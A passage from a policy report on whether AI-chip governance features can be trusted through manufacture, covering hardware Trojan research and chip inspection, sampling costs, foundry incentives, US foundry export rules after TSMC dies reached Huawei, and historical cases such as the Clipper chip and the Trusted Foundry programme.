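They also claimed that such Trojans could resist "fine-grain optical inspection" and comparison with chips known to be clean, according to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*. About a year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) contradicted the first part of that claim in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*. They took apart a chip that used the same kind of doping change to hide its design from competitors, and could tell all four combinations of dopant and underlying silicon apart with a scanning electron microscope. However, they had to image the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, which can take up to 16 times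 as many pictures as a layer of metal wiring. Inspectors can therefore detect doping changes, but only if they plan for this extra imaging.

### A one-gate Trojan in a working chip

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, had a sabotaged version of the open-source OR1200 processor manufactured using a 65-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean newer generations). Their Trojan stores a little electric charge each time a particular wire changes value. In normal use the charge leaks away, but a specially written program can make the wire change so rapidly that the charge builds up, until the processor gives that program full privileges. On an AI chip's security processor, such a program might be able to ignore a usage limit.

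The Trojan worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never set it off. The paper gives its size as less than 0.08% of the chip's area. This is a very cautious limit, since the trigger measures about 6.4 by 2 micrometres, or about 0.0006% of the 2.1-square-millimetre processor. It fitted into empty space already in the layout, so nothing else had to move.

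Yang and colleagues had an advantage over a real saboteur because they had laid out the processor themselves, so they knew which wire to watch and where the processor stored its privilege setting. A foundry would have to work this out from a layout without descriptive names. Yang and colleagues expect that a foundry could do so with the software designers use to check layouts, and they note that a public specification would make it easier. Open designs such as Caliptra therefore have a disadvantage, because a saboteur can learn from the published code what each part of the root of trust does.

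Functional testing checks a chip's answers only for the inputs tried, and no tester could try every sequence of inputs on a processor, so it cannot rule out a trigger that waits for an untried sequence. Even if a test program set off the A2 Trojan, the tester might not notice, since most programs run the same way with or without extra privileges.

Side-channel measurement looks for a Trojan's physical effects, such as extra power use, heat, delay or radio emissions. Yang and colleagues estimated from simulations that their trigger used at most half a microwatt. The processor used between 16,000 and 24,000 microwatts when running programs, and repeated measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts either way. The trigger also slowed the wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock cycle of about 4,000 picoseconds. IC fingerprinting, one of the earliest side-channel methods, can detect a Trojan only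 if it makes up at least 0.01% of the circuit. A Blackwell GPU draws about 1,000 watts, so half a microwatt would be one part in two billion of its power use.

Most side-channel methods also need a clean chip for comparison. If a foundry has altered a mask, every chip made from it has the same Trojan, so there is no clean chip to compare against. The designer could measure several chips and then take them apart to confirm that they were clean, but that only works if the designer can recognise a Trojan under the microscope. Some methods avoid the problem by comparing a chip's behaviour at different times, but the Trojan has to be set off for a difference to appear.

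Yang and colleagues concluded that the best defence was to monitor the chip's behaviour while it runs. Other researchers soon worked on defences against A2, including a runtime detector called R2D2 in 2018. *T-TER* (2019) proposed "tamper-evident routing", arranging a chip's wires so that tampering leaves signs. The designer can add either of these to the layout without controlling the fab. However, the foundry also makes any monitor on the chip, so a saboteur who knew about it could try to alter it too.

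### Comparing chips with their design files

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the most thorough test of whether inspectors can use a microscope to find small changes in chips. Endres Puschner and colleagues, who presented the work in 2023, had chips from four generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres) and the original design files. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them, Thorben Moos, made 40 small changes to the files. The test is still fair, because inspectors have to find a mismatch between a chip and its file whichever one was changed.

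The rest of the team did not know what Moos had changed or where. They prepared the chips with chemicals and mechanical polishing, took several thousand images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare the images with the files. These layers contain the standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, that designers arrange in rows. The software found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. There were about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000.

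Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the team's released images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their method locates the vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell, and checks whether their pattern matches another type of cell better than the one in the design file. They tested it on the 24 changes that swapped one standard cell for another, six on each chip.

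| Chip generation | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every swap, including the three that the first team had missed. It raised many false alarms at 65 nanometres because it mistook bright flaws in those images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they tend to fail for different reasons. The samples are very small. The first team found three of six swaps at 28 nanometres, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

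These results suggest that Yang and colleagues were somewhat too pessimistic about imaging. They wrote that an inspector would have little hope of spotting one extra gate among 100,000, but software can compare every cell with a design file without relying on a person's attention. However, Moos's changes were not copies of the A2 Trojan, and nobody seems to have run this comparison on the A2 chip.

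Dorschel and colleagues also found that some cells with different functions look the same from the back of the chip, a problem that better microscopes may not solve. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs had identical via patterns. The 40- and 90-nanometre libraries each had one such pair, and the 65-nanometre library had some that were nearly identical. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. Moos had not chosen his swaps to exploit this, but a knowledgeable saboteur would, and the new method would then miss most of the changes too.

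They altered the layout of Ibex, another open-source processor, to show what such swaps could do. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They simulated the altered layouts but did not manufacture them. A change this crude would probably not stay secret for long, because any program that tried to read protected memory would succeed. A Trojan with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps, which would give an inspector more to find.

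The designer can prevent the look-alike swaps with little effect on the chip's area, speed or power use. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. This increased the area by 0.013%, the delay by 0.047% and the power use by 0.022%. The foundry could still put one of the banned cells in the layout, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. A government could require this precaution of Nvidia without any authority over TSMC. Redesigning the library so that no two cells look alike would be a more lasting solution, but it would need the cooperation of the library's supplier, which is often the foundry.

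All of this assumes a saboteur who only swaps cells. The pictures show the lowest layers, so they would not reveal a change to the wiring higher up, and detecting a doping change would require the more expensive images that Sugawara and colleagues took. Dorschel and colleagues restrict the saboteur deliberately, writing that "no practical defenses are feasible" if a malicious foundry can do anything it likes. This seems too strong for a foundry that has to worry about being caught, since a government or a designer can vary its inspections, but it is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a chip has passed inspection.

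### From 28 nanometres to an AI chip

None of these experiments used a chip nearly as advanced as Nvidia's. Blackwell GPUs are made on a process that TSMC places in its 4-nanometre class, several generations after 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar the cells in each library looked. The average was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.50 in the 28-nanometre one. They expect similarity to keep rising as cells become smaller and more regular. They had only one library from each generation, so some of the difference may be due to the particular libraries they used.

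The size of AI chips also makes inspection harder. A chip with 80 billion transistors could plausibly have a billion standard cells. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, inspecting it would produce about 330,000 false alarms. A person who spent a minute on each would need nearly three working years.

Inspecting a second chip would remove much of the work of checking false alarms. An altered mask changes the same cell on every chip, while dust is unlikely to land on the same cell twice. If false alarms were random, only about 110 cells in a billion would trigger them on both chips. The real number would be higher because alarms caused by the design, such as two cells that look alike, would repeat.

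X-ray imaging could in principle inspect a chip without destroying it, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, methods that are sharp enough have so far needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Infrared imaging needs less equipment but shows less detail. Inspectors could not use either method on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so they would still have to choose a sample.

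### How many chips to take apart

If a foundry has altered 1% of a designer's chips, a random sample of 300 gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the inspector recognises one only half the time, the chance falls to about 78%, and a 95% chance requires about 600 chips. Increasing the sample doesn't help if the change is invisible under the microscope.

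For an altered mask, one sample is enough if the microscope can show the change. If each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding it, inspecting five chips gives a 97% chance of finding it at least once. The inspections are independent when the obstacle is dust or a blurred image, but not when the saboteur has used look-alike cells, because the change is then equally hard to see on every chip.

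At about $55,000 each, 300 Blackwell GPUs would cost $16.5 million, only 0.03% of the value of a million of them. To check for mask changes, the designer could use dies that failed testing and would otherwise be scrapped, since the mask prints the same change on good and bad dies. Preparing, photographing and checking the chips would cost much more than the chips themselves.

Sampling is poor at detecting a handful of altered chips. If ten chips in 100,000 are altered, the inspector has to destroy about 26,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. But ten chips matter little for most governance purposes. Someone who wants to train a large model in secret needs thousands of chips, and if 1,000 of the 100,000 are altered, the 300-chip sample is enough. A few altered chips would matter more if each one revealed a secret shared by all the others, which is a good reason to avoid shared secrets.

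The sample also has to be random. If the foundry chose which chips to send to the laboratory, it would send good ones. The designer or a government inspector can avoid this by choosing from finished stock, after the chips have been packaged and have left the foundry's control. This requires an accurate copy of the layout and access to the designer's warehouse, but not to the fab. The inspector would have to trust the designer to supply the true layout, since a file that already included a back door would match the chip.

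### Splitting manufacture between two fabs

A designer can also keep the foundry from seeing the whole circuit. In split manufacturing, an untrusted fab makes the transistors and a trusted one adds some of the wires. The untrusted fab then has to guess what each part does before sabotaging it. This makes sabotage harder, but it doesn't prove that the finished chip is unaltered.

Yang and colleagues were sceptical of this defence. They cited researchers who had recovered up to 96% of the missing wires from knowledge of how design software arranges circuits. The untrusted fab also still makes the parts of the chip that their Trojan attacks. Hiding even the lowest layer of wires from that fab might stop the Trojan, but the trusted fab would then have to make millions of extremely fine connections to another company's wafers. In 2016, Yang and colleagues knew of no manufactured chip that had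 shown this to be possible.

To add an AI chip's lowest wires, the trusted fab would need equipment nearly as advanced as TSMC's. A government that controlled such a fab might as well have it make the whole chip. Putting the governance feature on a separate, slower chip made by a trusted fab would be much easier, but the AI chip could still run regardless of that chip's signals or send it false data.

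### Whether a foundry would do it

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry inserting a Trojan into a commercial chip. Becker and colleagues said in 2013 that nobody had found a real hardware Trojan of any kind, and that all the examples came from academic research. In the 2014 extended version of *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues still knew of none reported in practice. Dorschel and colleagues (2026) argue that the threat is severe, but the examples they discuss were built or designed by researchers. As with the roots of trust, the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that sabotage has never happened.

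A company like TSMC has a strong financial incentive not to sabotage chips. Suppose smugglers wanted 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, worth $550 million, and would pay the foundry an extra 20%, or $110 million, for a hidden way around the location check. If exposure would cost the foundry $100 billion in lost customers, sabotage would lose money on average once the chance of exposure passed about 0.1%. Both the payment and the loss are guesses, but the loss would have to be hundreds of times smaller before the decision became difficult. The foundry would also have to alter the chips months before it knew who would receive them.

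A $1 million bribe is trivial to TSMC but could be very attractive to one of its engineers, who would not bear most of the company's loss. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the layout files could swap cells, and the normal production process would then copy the change. That person would still have to understand the design and choose a change that the tests would miss. Dorschel and colleagues recommend digitally signed layout files, strict limits on who can open them, and a log of every edit. A designer can require these measures in its contract with the foundry, but it would need a right of audit to know that the foundry was following them.

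The government of the country where the fab is located could change the whole company's incentives by ordering the foundry to cooperate and promising immunity. It could also give the same orders to a packaging firm or test site in its territory. Safeguards that rely on separate companies not colluding would then fail. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to score the severity of threats when attackers at different stages work together. This method could help a designer decide which two steps should never be in the same country.

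A state may also want abilities it can't buy, such as disabling a rival's chips or letting its own chips escape a limit. This is not an obvious danger to the present US export controls. Taiwan depends on American support for its defence and on TSMC for much of its income, so it has little reason to help smugglers supply China. The United States is unlikely to sabotage its own location check on chips made in Arizona. The risk would be much greater if China took control of Taiwan's fabs, or if its intelligence services recruited people inside them. The threat of losing foreign customers would not deter a government that already expected to lose them in a war.

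## Huawei's chips at TSMC and the rules for foundries

The US government can't tell Huawei what to put in its AI chips, but it can bar TSMC from supplying Huawei. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC still made large numbers of dies that ended up in Huawei's AI processors, after taking the order from another Chinese company. BIS responded with a rule that makes foundries treat most advanced chips as restricted unless a trusted company vouches for them. A governance mandate that worked through the fab would probably resemble this rule.

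### How the dies reached Huawei

heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that trade restrictions have prevented TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. According to TechSpot, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei then gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo is an ally of Bitmain, a supplier of cryptocurrency-mining hardware, so an order from Sophgo for powerful computing chips may not have looked strange.

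In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes products apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B processor. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, and Verdict reports that the TSMC chips were the reason.

The physical evidence is strong, because TechInsights had the die in its laboratory. Reuters' unnamed sources said the die matched Sophgo's order, and the blacklisting suggests that US officials believed this. Huawei is still only alleged to have handed over its designs, and heise online reports that both sides deny TSMC supplied Huawei through Sophgo. Members of Congress now call Sophgo a front company as if this were settled, but no court seems to have ruled on it.

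Estimates of the number of dies vary. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*, citing Reuters, gives nearly 3 million. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Huawei "allegedly" obtained more than 2 million. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two compute dies, so 3 million dies would be enough for about 1.5 million processors.

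No public evidence shows that TSMC knew where the dies were going. That may not clear it, because US export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and investigators can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out. Investigators would therefore want to know what TSMC asked Sophgo and whether the answers made sense.

In April 2025 two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it (Claims Journal). The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so a fine of $1 billion implies sales of at least $500 million, which for 3 million dies would be about $170 each. The actual penalty could be far smaller. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million for shipping drives worth more than $1.1 billion to Huawei, a penalty of at most 27% of their value.

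The Commerce Department normally begins such a case with a proposed charging letter that lists the violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. The department had taken no official action against TSMC when Tom's Hardware published *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China in August 2026, Representative Moolenaar still described the penalty as potential.

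### How US law reaches a fab in Taiwan

The US government relies on the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign-made goods as if they were American. The rule has several versions, and whether each applies depends on how the product was made and where, or to whom, it is going.

A chip meets the production test if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that plant, is a product of such technology. An American etching machine in a Taiwanese fab can be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that making advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools, so in practice almost every such chip meets the test.

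The other half of the test has expanded. In October 2022 BIS applied it to advanced computing chips bound for China. A year later it added 13 Chinese companies to its blacklist, the Entity List, under a designation that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain requires foundries to get a licence before sending them chips. The version for advanced computing chips now applies worldwide. BIS kept that scope when it revised its rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

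If a chip meets both tests, TSMC needs whatever licence an American exporter would need. The rule covers shipping chips to another country and transferring them within one, so TSMC could lawfully make a die but be barred from delivering it to the customer without a licence. US officials can fine TSMC, which has plants in Arizona and gets much of its revenue from American customers, and can cut off its supply of American tools, but they have no power to enter a fab in Taiwan and stop production.

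### The presumption about advanced chips

Foundries used to depend heavily on what designers told them about a chip's performance. In October 2023 BIS told them to treat a product as suspect if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips use. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the export limits. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have a packaging firm combine it with others into a product well above it.

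The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives two reasons why a foundry often can't judge a chip's speed by reading its design. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's confidential design file, and even with the file it can be hard to tell how fast the chip will be. BIS therefore chose properties that are easier to check. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can work out with the packaging firm how many transistors the finished product has.

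The January 2025 rule covers logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to ship one must presume it is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The designer or the packager can overcome the presumption in three ways.

An **approved designer** can attest that its chip falls below the limits. BIS put 33 companies on the first list, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet, Broadcom and MediaTek. An interagency committee decides on additions after reviewing each applicant's compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent misuse and diversion.

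An **authorised designer** can do the same, but with more paperwork. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of the mostly allied countries that US rules place in groups A:1 and A:5, and its ultimate parent can't be in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It gives the foundry information about itself and its chips, and the foundry sends BIS quarterly reports. The foundry's questionnaire covers warning signs such as a customer that seems to be overpaying or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has also had to apply for approved status to qualify, and the designer loses authorised status 180 days after applying, according to ArentFox Schiff, another law firm.

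For other designers, the foundry or an approved packaging firm can confirm that the finished product has few enough transistors. This prevents a customer from collecting bare dies and having an unknown firm assemble them. The first list of approved firms had 24 packagers, including Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* mentions a threshold of 30 billion transistors for chips without HBM.

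This rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo shipments. Sophgo was Chinese, so it could not have been approved or authorised. *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, describes TSMC's exports as unpackaged dies, which would have failed the packaging test.

### One order from Israel

Suppose an Israeli start-up designs a chip for inspecting network traffic and orders it from TSMC on a 7-nanometre process. Each die has an area of 200 square millimetres, and the process fits about 90 million transistors into each square millimetre. TSMC can estimate the total without opening the design:

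200 × 90 million = 18 billion transistors

The process is more advanced than 16 nanometres, so TSMC must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip. The start-up is not on the approved list, and it can't be authorised because Israel is not a qualifying country.

Until November 2026 the start-up could have used the packaging test. It could have had TSMC send the dies to Amkor, which could have confirmed that each finished chip contained one die, 18 billion transistors and no HBM. If the start-up had asked for two dies in each package, the chip would have failed the test, because its 36 billion transistors would have exceeded the 30-billion limit.

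On 19 November BIS closed that route to designers that are based in certain countries, including Israel, or whose ultimate parent is based in one. TSMC now needs a licence to ship the start-up's chips even if they have nothing to do with AI. The start-up could apply to join the approved list but would have to wait for the committee. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israeli designers as likely to face immediate disruption.

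| Designer | How the presumption could be overcome from January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia or MediaTek | Its own attestation | Its own attestation |
| Authorised, in Taiwan or a qualifying country | Its own attestation, with quarterly reports by the foundry | Its own attestation, with quarterly reports by the foundry |
| Neither, in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Israel | Transistor count confirmed by the foundry or an approved packager | Not possible, so the foundry needs a licence |
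| Neither, in another country | Transistor count confirmed by the foundry or an approved packager | Apparently still the transistor count |

### Eighteen months of uncertainty

The presumption in the January 2025 rule only put a chip in a category. A separate rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send chips in that category anywhere in the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could then argue that it no longer needed a licence to send a Singaporean customer's chip to Singapore, even if it had to presume that the chip was an AI chip.

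It is not clear how many foundries acted on this argument. Moolenaar wrote in August 2026 that many companies seemed to be following the stricter interpretation, but he worried that others could adopt the looser one or use it as a defence against future penalties.

In June, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to deal with foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms that ordered custom chips from foundries, according to the Miami Herald. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Kessler that ending enforcement had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement it relied on. In her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she noted that BIS had issued guidance on 31 May and 17 June without mentioning the problem. BIS originally uploaded the June guidance under a filename containing "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry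 due-diligence rule, but later changed the filename. Warren also complained that Kessler, who had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would be illegal, had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

Moolenaar suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) either issue guidance confirming that foundries still needed licences, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and give foundries a separate worldwide requirement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely follows the second suggestion. Holland & Knight describe a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips that foundries and packagers ship for designers that are neither approved nor authorised.

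The new rule has been in force since 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had put some shipments on hold for Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance, and that the delays could extend beyond AI to chips for phones and cars. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC has not confirmed this. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea that losing the packaging route will hurt Samsung's foundry and local packaging firms. BIS does not seem to have penalised anyone under the foundry rule yet.

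### Refusing chips without a governance feature

BIS could probably use the same power to require a governance feature. It could presume that every advanced AI chip lacks the feature and require a licence to ship the chip unless an approved designer attests that the chip has it. The Chip Security Act's exemption for fabricators would probably not prevent this, since the Act leaves the existing export powers in place.

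BIS could make the feature a condition of staying on the approved list, possibly without giving foundries a new duty. The committee already considers whether a company on the list can guard against the diversion of computing power. A designer that refused to include the feature would lose the easiest way to get its chips out of TSMC. This would affect MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, as much as Nvidia. A foreign designer that no US law could bind directly would have to comply or find a foundry that used no US technology.

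The more BIS trusted the designers, the less the foundry would have to inspect. If an attestation were enough, TSMC would only have to check that it came from a company on the list. This would take very little work, but it would not test whether the designer was telling the truth.

BIS could also require the foundry to look for a particular circuit in the layout. Software could search for the circuit if it were a standard block with a fixed shape for each manufacturing process, but finding the block would not show that it was connected to anything. Counting transistors would not help either, because Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would add at most 0.5% to an H100's transistors, less than the likely error in an estimate based on the die's area.

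The foundry would need the full circuit description, an explanation of how the parts fitted together and probably the firmware to find out whether the feature worked. Designers guard these closely, and the contracts that prevent foundries from studying design files would have to change. If the feature were a location check that used an existing key, the foundry might see nothing unusual in the layout, because the function is in firmware loaded later.

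Testing finished chips would be more practical. An approved packager could power up each chip, send it a challenge and check the signed reply, much as packagers now vouch for transistor counts. The packager would not need the design file. But the designer could later sign firmware that removed the function, so BIS would still have to rely on the designer after the chip left the packager.

The foundry rule is therefore much better at extending US legal reach to foreign designers than at assuring that they comply. It might not have caught a front company more careful than Sophgo, such as one with a real office in an allied country and believable answers to the questionnaire. Such a company could just as easily sign a false statement about a location circuit.

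### Huawei's chips from SMIC

All of this depends on the designer needing a foundry that the United States can punish. Huawei also uses SMIC, China's largest foundry. In testimony to a House committee on behalf of the technology industry, Oxman (2026) cited a chip that Huawei released in 2023, which was made in China on a 7-nanometre-class process.

The foreign direct product rule formally covers SMIC because its fabs contain American equipment. But the US government has already blacklisted both SMIC and Huawei, and neither has fabs in the United States that it could lose by disobeying. SMIC has some American customers but earns far more from Chinese ones. BIS therefore has little hope of making SMIC refuse an order from Huawei, let alone check Huawei's layouts.

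Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes a count of the AI chips SMIC makes for Huawei, so the number is uncertain. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year. That figure is now well out of date, and it came from an official with an interest in showing that export controls worked. If each of those processors used two dies, TSMC's nearly 3 million dies would equal more than seven years of production at that rate.

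Those dies also make Huawei's sales a poor guide to SMIC's output, because Huawei could keep selling processors from its stockpile for some time, whatever SMIC could make. In December 2025 Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, not China (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025)).

The United States' main remaining influence over SMIC is through the machines SMIC buys. McGuire (2025) testified to Congress that chipmaking equipment accounts for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. In an April 2026 letter, Moolenaar asked the administration to use the foreign direct product rule to control shipments of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands to advanced Chinese fabs, whether or not the Dutch government agreed. Such controls can reduce how many chips SMIC makes, but they can't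 add location checks or usage limits to them.

The US government can also pressure buyers outside China. Oxman says Huawei is trying to export its AI chips. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Ascend processors could violate US export law, because Huawei probably had them made without the necessary licences. A data-centre company in Malaysia that also wanted Nvidia's chips would have to take this warning seriously. The warning has little effect inside China, where only the Chinese government can order Huawei and SMIC to add a governance feature.

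## Government control of manufacture and testing in the United States

US export rules can require TSMC to refuse an order, but they don't put American officials inside its factories. The US government has gone further with some chips made or tested in the United States. In 1993 it began sending officers to watch a contractor load keys into the Clipper encryption chip. Since 2004 the Defense Department has paid for access to fabs whose staff have security clearances. A January 2026 rule requires companies to have an independent American laboratory test certain AI chips before selling them to China.

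### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary telephones, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use it, and in return the government agreed to buy many of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

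The alternative was the Clipper chip. It encrypted calls with a strong cipher, but the government held a copy of each chip's permanent key. At the start of a call, the chip sent an "access field" containing that call's key, encrypted with the permanent key. Investigators with a court order could record the call, obtain the permanent key, and use it to recover the call's key and decrypt the conversation. To stop users from leaving out the access field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a field that looked genuine.

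The NSA specified what the chip should do and designed its cipher. Mykotronx, a contractor, designed the circuits, and VLSI Technology fabricated them. According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the government chose Mykotronx for its experience with cryptographic chips, its secure premises and its cleared staff, and VLSI Technology for its ability to make chips that resisted reverse engineering. The NSA had to approve the manufacture of any such chip.

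The cipher was kept secret to stop anyone from building a compatible device without the access field, so reverse engineering was a concern. NIST cited estimates that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse engineer the chip.

The chips left the fab without keys. Mykotronx programmed them later, in batches, in the type of secure facility the government uses for its most sensitive secrets. Denning and Smid describe the procedure in detail in *Key Escrowing Today*. Both were involved in the programme, Smid as its manager and Denning as one of its outside reviewers.

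NIST and the Treasury Department each held a share of every chip's permanent key. An officer from each agency had to be in the room while someone else ran the programming machine. If either officer stepped out, everyone had to leave, and only the two officers together could reopen the door.

A workstation generated two random numbers for each chip. One was the permanent key and the other was the first agency's share. To make the second agency's share, the workstation compared the two numbers bit by bit and wrote a 1 wherever they differed. With a four-bit key, this could give:

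| | |
|---|---|
| Permanent key | 1011 |
| First agency's share | 0110 |
| Second agency's share | 1101 |

Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011. The real keys had 80 bits. Someone with only one share knew nothing about the key, because every possible key was still equally likely. The workstation encrypted the shares and copied them to floppy disks, which the officers carried back to their agencies in numbered, tamper-evident packages.

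This arrangement guarded against a dishonest officer, but not against the government as a whole, since both agencies answered to the president. It also depended on people following the procedure. NIST acknowledged that the chip itself did not enforce control by two parties.

Programming raised the price of a chip from $16 to $26, according to the Crypto Museum. NIST estimated that the system for storing and releasing the keys would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. At 100,000 chips a year, the running costs alone would have been $160 per chip, about six times the price of a programmed chip.

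### A flaw that officials had accepted

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that the check on the access field was too weak. A user could substitute a useless field that the other chip would still accept, and so use the encryption without giving investigators access.

Tighter control of manufacturing or key loading could not have prevented this flaw, because it was in the design. NIST said in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that government researchers had already recognised that a user willing to take enough time and trouble could nullify the feature, and had accepted the risk. It added that Blaze's method was too slow to be much use for telephone calls, and that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely use a different encryption device.

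The remedy was also in the design. Denning and Smid wrote that production versions of a related plug-in card would count faulty access fields and could lock up after too many.

Outside testing did more to expose the problem than supervision of the programming room. The government had invited independent cryptographers to review the secret cipher, and they reported no significant risk of a hidden way in. Blaze instead examined how the chip made its user send the access field. He could do this because the NSA had lent him a sample card that let his computer use the chip's functions directly, and had agreed that he could publish his results. A governance feature would benefit from the same kind of outside testing before the designer put it into a million GPUs.

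Clipper failed in the market even though the government specified the chip, approved its makers and watched its programming. Nobody outside the government had to use it, and the government gave customers no reason to want it. Nearly all the comments that NIST received from industry and individuals opposed it. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip, which was defunct by 1996.

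### The Trusted Foundry programme

The government's concern with Clipper was the person using the chip. Ten years later, the Defense Department worried that a foreign factory might tamper with chips for American weapons.

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called for a strategy to secure the supply of chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme the next year and signed a ten-year contract with IBM.

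In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) explained the reasons to Congress on behalf of its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Most chipmaking had moved abroad, mainly to Asia, which gave adversaries more chances to corrupt chips or steal designs. The Defense Department bought too few chips to have much influence over commercial manufacturers, and it needed some of them for decades after the rest of the market had switched to newer ones. IBM was the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips the department wanted.

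From 2006 the department also accredited suppliers of older technology. To qualify, they needed security clearances for their premises and staff. By August 2014 there were 64 accredited suppliers, including IBM, and 16 of them could fabricate chips. The programme also covers design, packaging and testing, which is why the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies calls the name "Trusted Foundry" a misnomer.

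Accreditation assesses the people and processes that produce a chip, not the chip itself. Background checks may reveal a reason to distrust an engineer, and guarded premises make it harder for an outsider to swap a mask, but neither can show whether a finished chip contains an extra gate. Accreditation would not have revealed Clipper's flaw either, because people with security clearances had designed the chip.

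### Losing access to the newest processes

The department had only one supplier of advanced chips, IBM. Mak found that firms had made little use of the other accredited suppliers, mainly because those suppliers lacked the technology. The strategy dealt with preventing malicious changes and protecting secrets, but not with the risk that IBM might leave the business.

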